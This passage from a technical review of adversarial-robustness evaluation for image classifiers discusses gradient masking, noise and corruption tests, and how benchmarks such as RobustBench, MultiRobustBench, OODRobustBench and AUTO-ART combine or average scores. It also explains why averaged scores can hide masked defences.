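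Random defences need repeated runs. They also produce misleadingly flat curves if they add noise of their own. Independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if a defence adds noise with σ = 0.25 and the test adds σ = 0.1, the total is

√(0.25² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.27

The test has raised the noise by only 8%, so accuracy will barely fall. The defence may already have lowered clean accuracy in flattening the curve, so a small drop does not show that the classifier tolerates noise well. Absolute scores are more informative here than the share of clean accuracy kept.

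A corruption test can be meaningless if the model was trained on the same corruptions. Mu and Gilmer trained a digit classifier on each MNIST-C corruption and tested it on that same corruption, which raised average accuracy from 91.2% to 99.2%. When they instead trained on 30 corruptions and tested on a 31st, leaving out each of the 31 once, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

That average combines large gains and losses. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87% without any shifted digits in training, while accuracy on rescaled digits fell from 96% to 85%. This is another reason to leave out whole families of corruptions. The evaluator should also list all of the defence's training data, including that of any denoiser.

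### How current benchmarks combine the tests

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) keeps attacks and corruptions on separate leaderboards. The corruption leaderboard ranks models by average accuracy over all corruption types and severities, while the attack leaderboards use AutoAttack and also show any lower accuracy found with another attack. To keep out gradient masking, the attack leaderboards exclude classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, give random outputs, or run an optimisation loop before making a prediction. These rules exclude many of the defences for which a noise test might have been useful.

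AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one defence that met the rules. It reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack had lowered the score by more than ten points after the gradient attacks finished, so Croce and colleagues reran it with 30 random starts instead of one and got 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. This check does not use corruption scores.

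*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including colour changes and small spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each, but included no common corruptions. To save time, it ran only two of AutoAttack's four components for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, leaving out Square Attack. That makes gradient masking harder to notice, although the benchmark accepts only models that meet the same three rules as RobustBench.

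OODRobustBench goes furthest in combining the two kinds of test, because it attacks images that are already corrupted. It covers 706 models, most of which Li and colleagues trained, and also tests them on other photo datasets and against attacks they had not been trained to resist.

AUTO-ART, which Talluri released in 2026, screens for masking before it runs attacks under several distance measures. It flags masking when at least two of its three signals exceed their thresholds. The screen detected 11 of 12 set-ups with known masking, but Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length to reach that detection rate on those same 12 set-ups, so the figure probably overstates how well the screen would do on new ones. The tool has no corruption suite, so an evaluator would need to add one. It also includes attacks on audio, text and language-model agents, but Talluri tested the masking screen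 only on CIFAR-10 image classifiers.

### What the correlations show

Several benchmarks report that models more robust to adversarial attacks also tend to be more robust to corruptions. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with the clearest improvement among models trained against ℓ2 attacks. Li and colleagues object that this result comes from only 39 models with similar architectures and three kinds of data shift.

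Their own correlation is much tighter but answers a different question. Across CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, a straight line explains 98% of the variation:

robust accuracy on corrupted images ≈ 0.79 × robust accuracy on ordinary images − 4.2

A model with 60% robust accuracy on ordinary images should therefore have about 43% on corrupted ones. But both figures come from attacks. If masking causes an attack to miss adversarial examples on ordinary images, the attack may also miss them on corrupted images, and the masked model could lie close to the line. So a check for masking needs one score that doesn't depend on an attack.

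The fit is also weaker for noise, the category that matters most here, explaining 86% of the variation for Gaussian noise and 81% for impulse noise. One network trained by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9 points. Li and colleagues saw smaller drops in models trained with AutoAugment and similar methods.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares 229 image classifiers on seven datasets. It measures the probability that a classifier stays correct when a random change is added within a set distance of the image, and compares this with accuracy under four attacks. Adversarial training usually improved both. Training aimed at random changes improved robustness to those changes and kept clean accuracy higher, but gave up some adversarial robustness. This fits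 the earlier results for networks trained on noise, although the random changes in *PRBench* are much smaller than those in the noise test.

None of these studies set out to include masked defences, and RobustBench's rules were written to exclude them. A correlation among models whose defences mostly work can't show how often a masked defence would also do well on corrupted images.

### Why an average hides masking

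Gradient masking shows up as a disagreement between scores, either high robust accuracy alongside a flat noise curve or a gradient attack that does worse than random search. Averaging the scores hides this disagreement. Croce and colleagues note that DEEPSEC, an older benchmark, was criticized for averaging over attacks instead of reporting the worst case.

MultiRobustBench shows that an average score can hide very poor worst-case performance, even without gradient masking. It scores a model on each attack by dividing the model's accuracy by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack, then multiplying by 100. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30, and every model did worse than random guessing under its worst attack. In a further experiment, the average score rose with longer training while the worst-case score fell.

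Adding corruption scores to the average would make matters worse. One CIFAR-10 network in OODRobustBench, trained only for robustness to corruptions, classifies 83.5% of corrupted and otherwise shifted images correctly but has 1% robust accuracy. If someone masked its gradients so that the attack measured 60% robust accuracy, the high corruption score would raise the mean of its two scores to 71.8%, which would put it third among the 20 adversarial defences that Li and colleagues list.

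AUTO-ART's "security score" has a similar weakness:

S = 0.4 × clean accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified share

A masked model with 90% clean accuracy, no certificate and a 30% attack success rate would score 0.64, higher than the 0.55 for an adversarially trained model with 87% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate. If better attacks always succeeded against the masked model, its score would drop to 0.36. The tool offers a safer setting that fails any model with a masking flag, whatever its score. But the screen also flagged two adversarially trained models, so an evaluator would do better to treat a flag as a reason to run adaptive attacks than as a final verdict.
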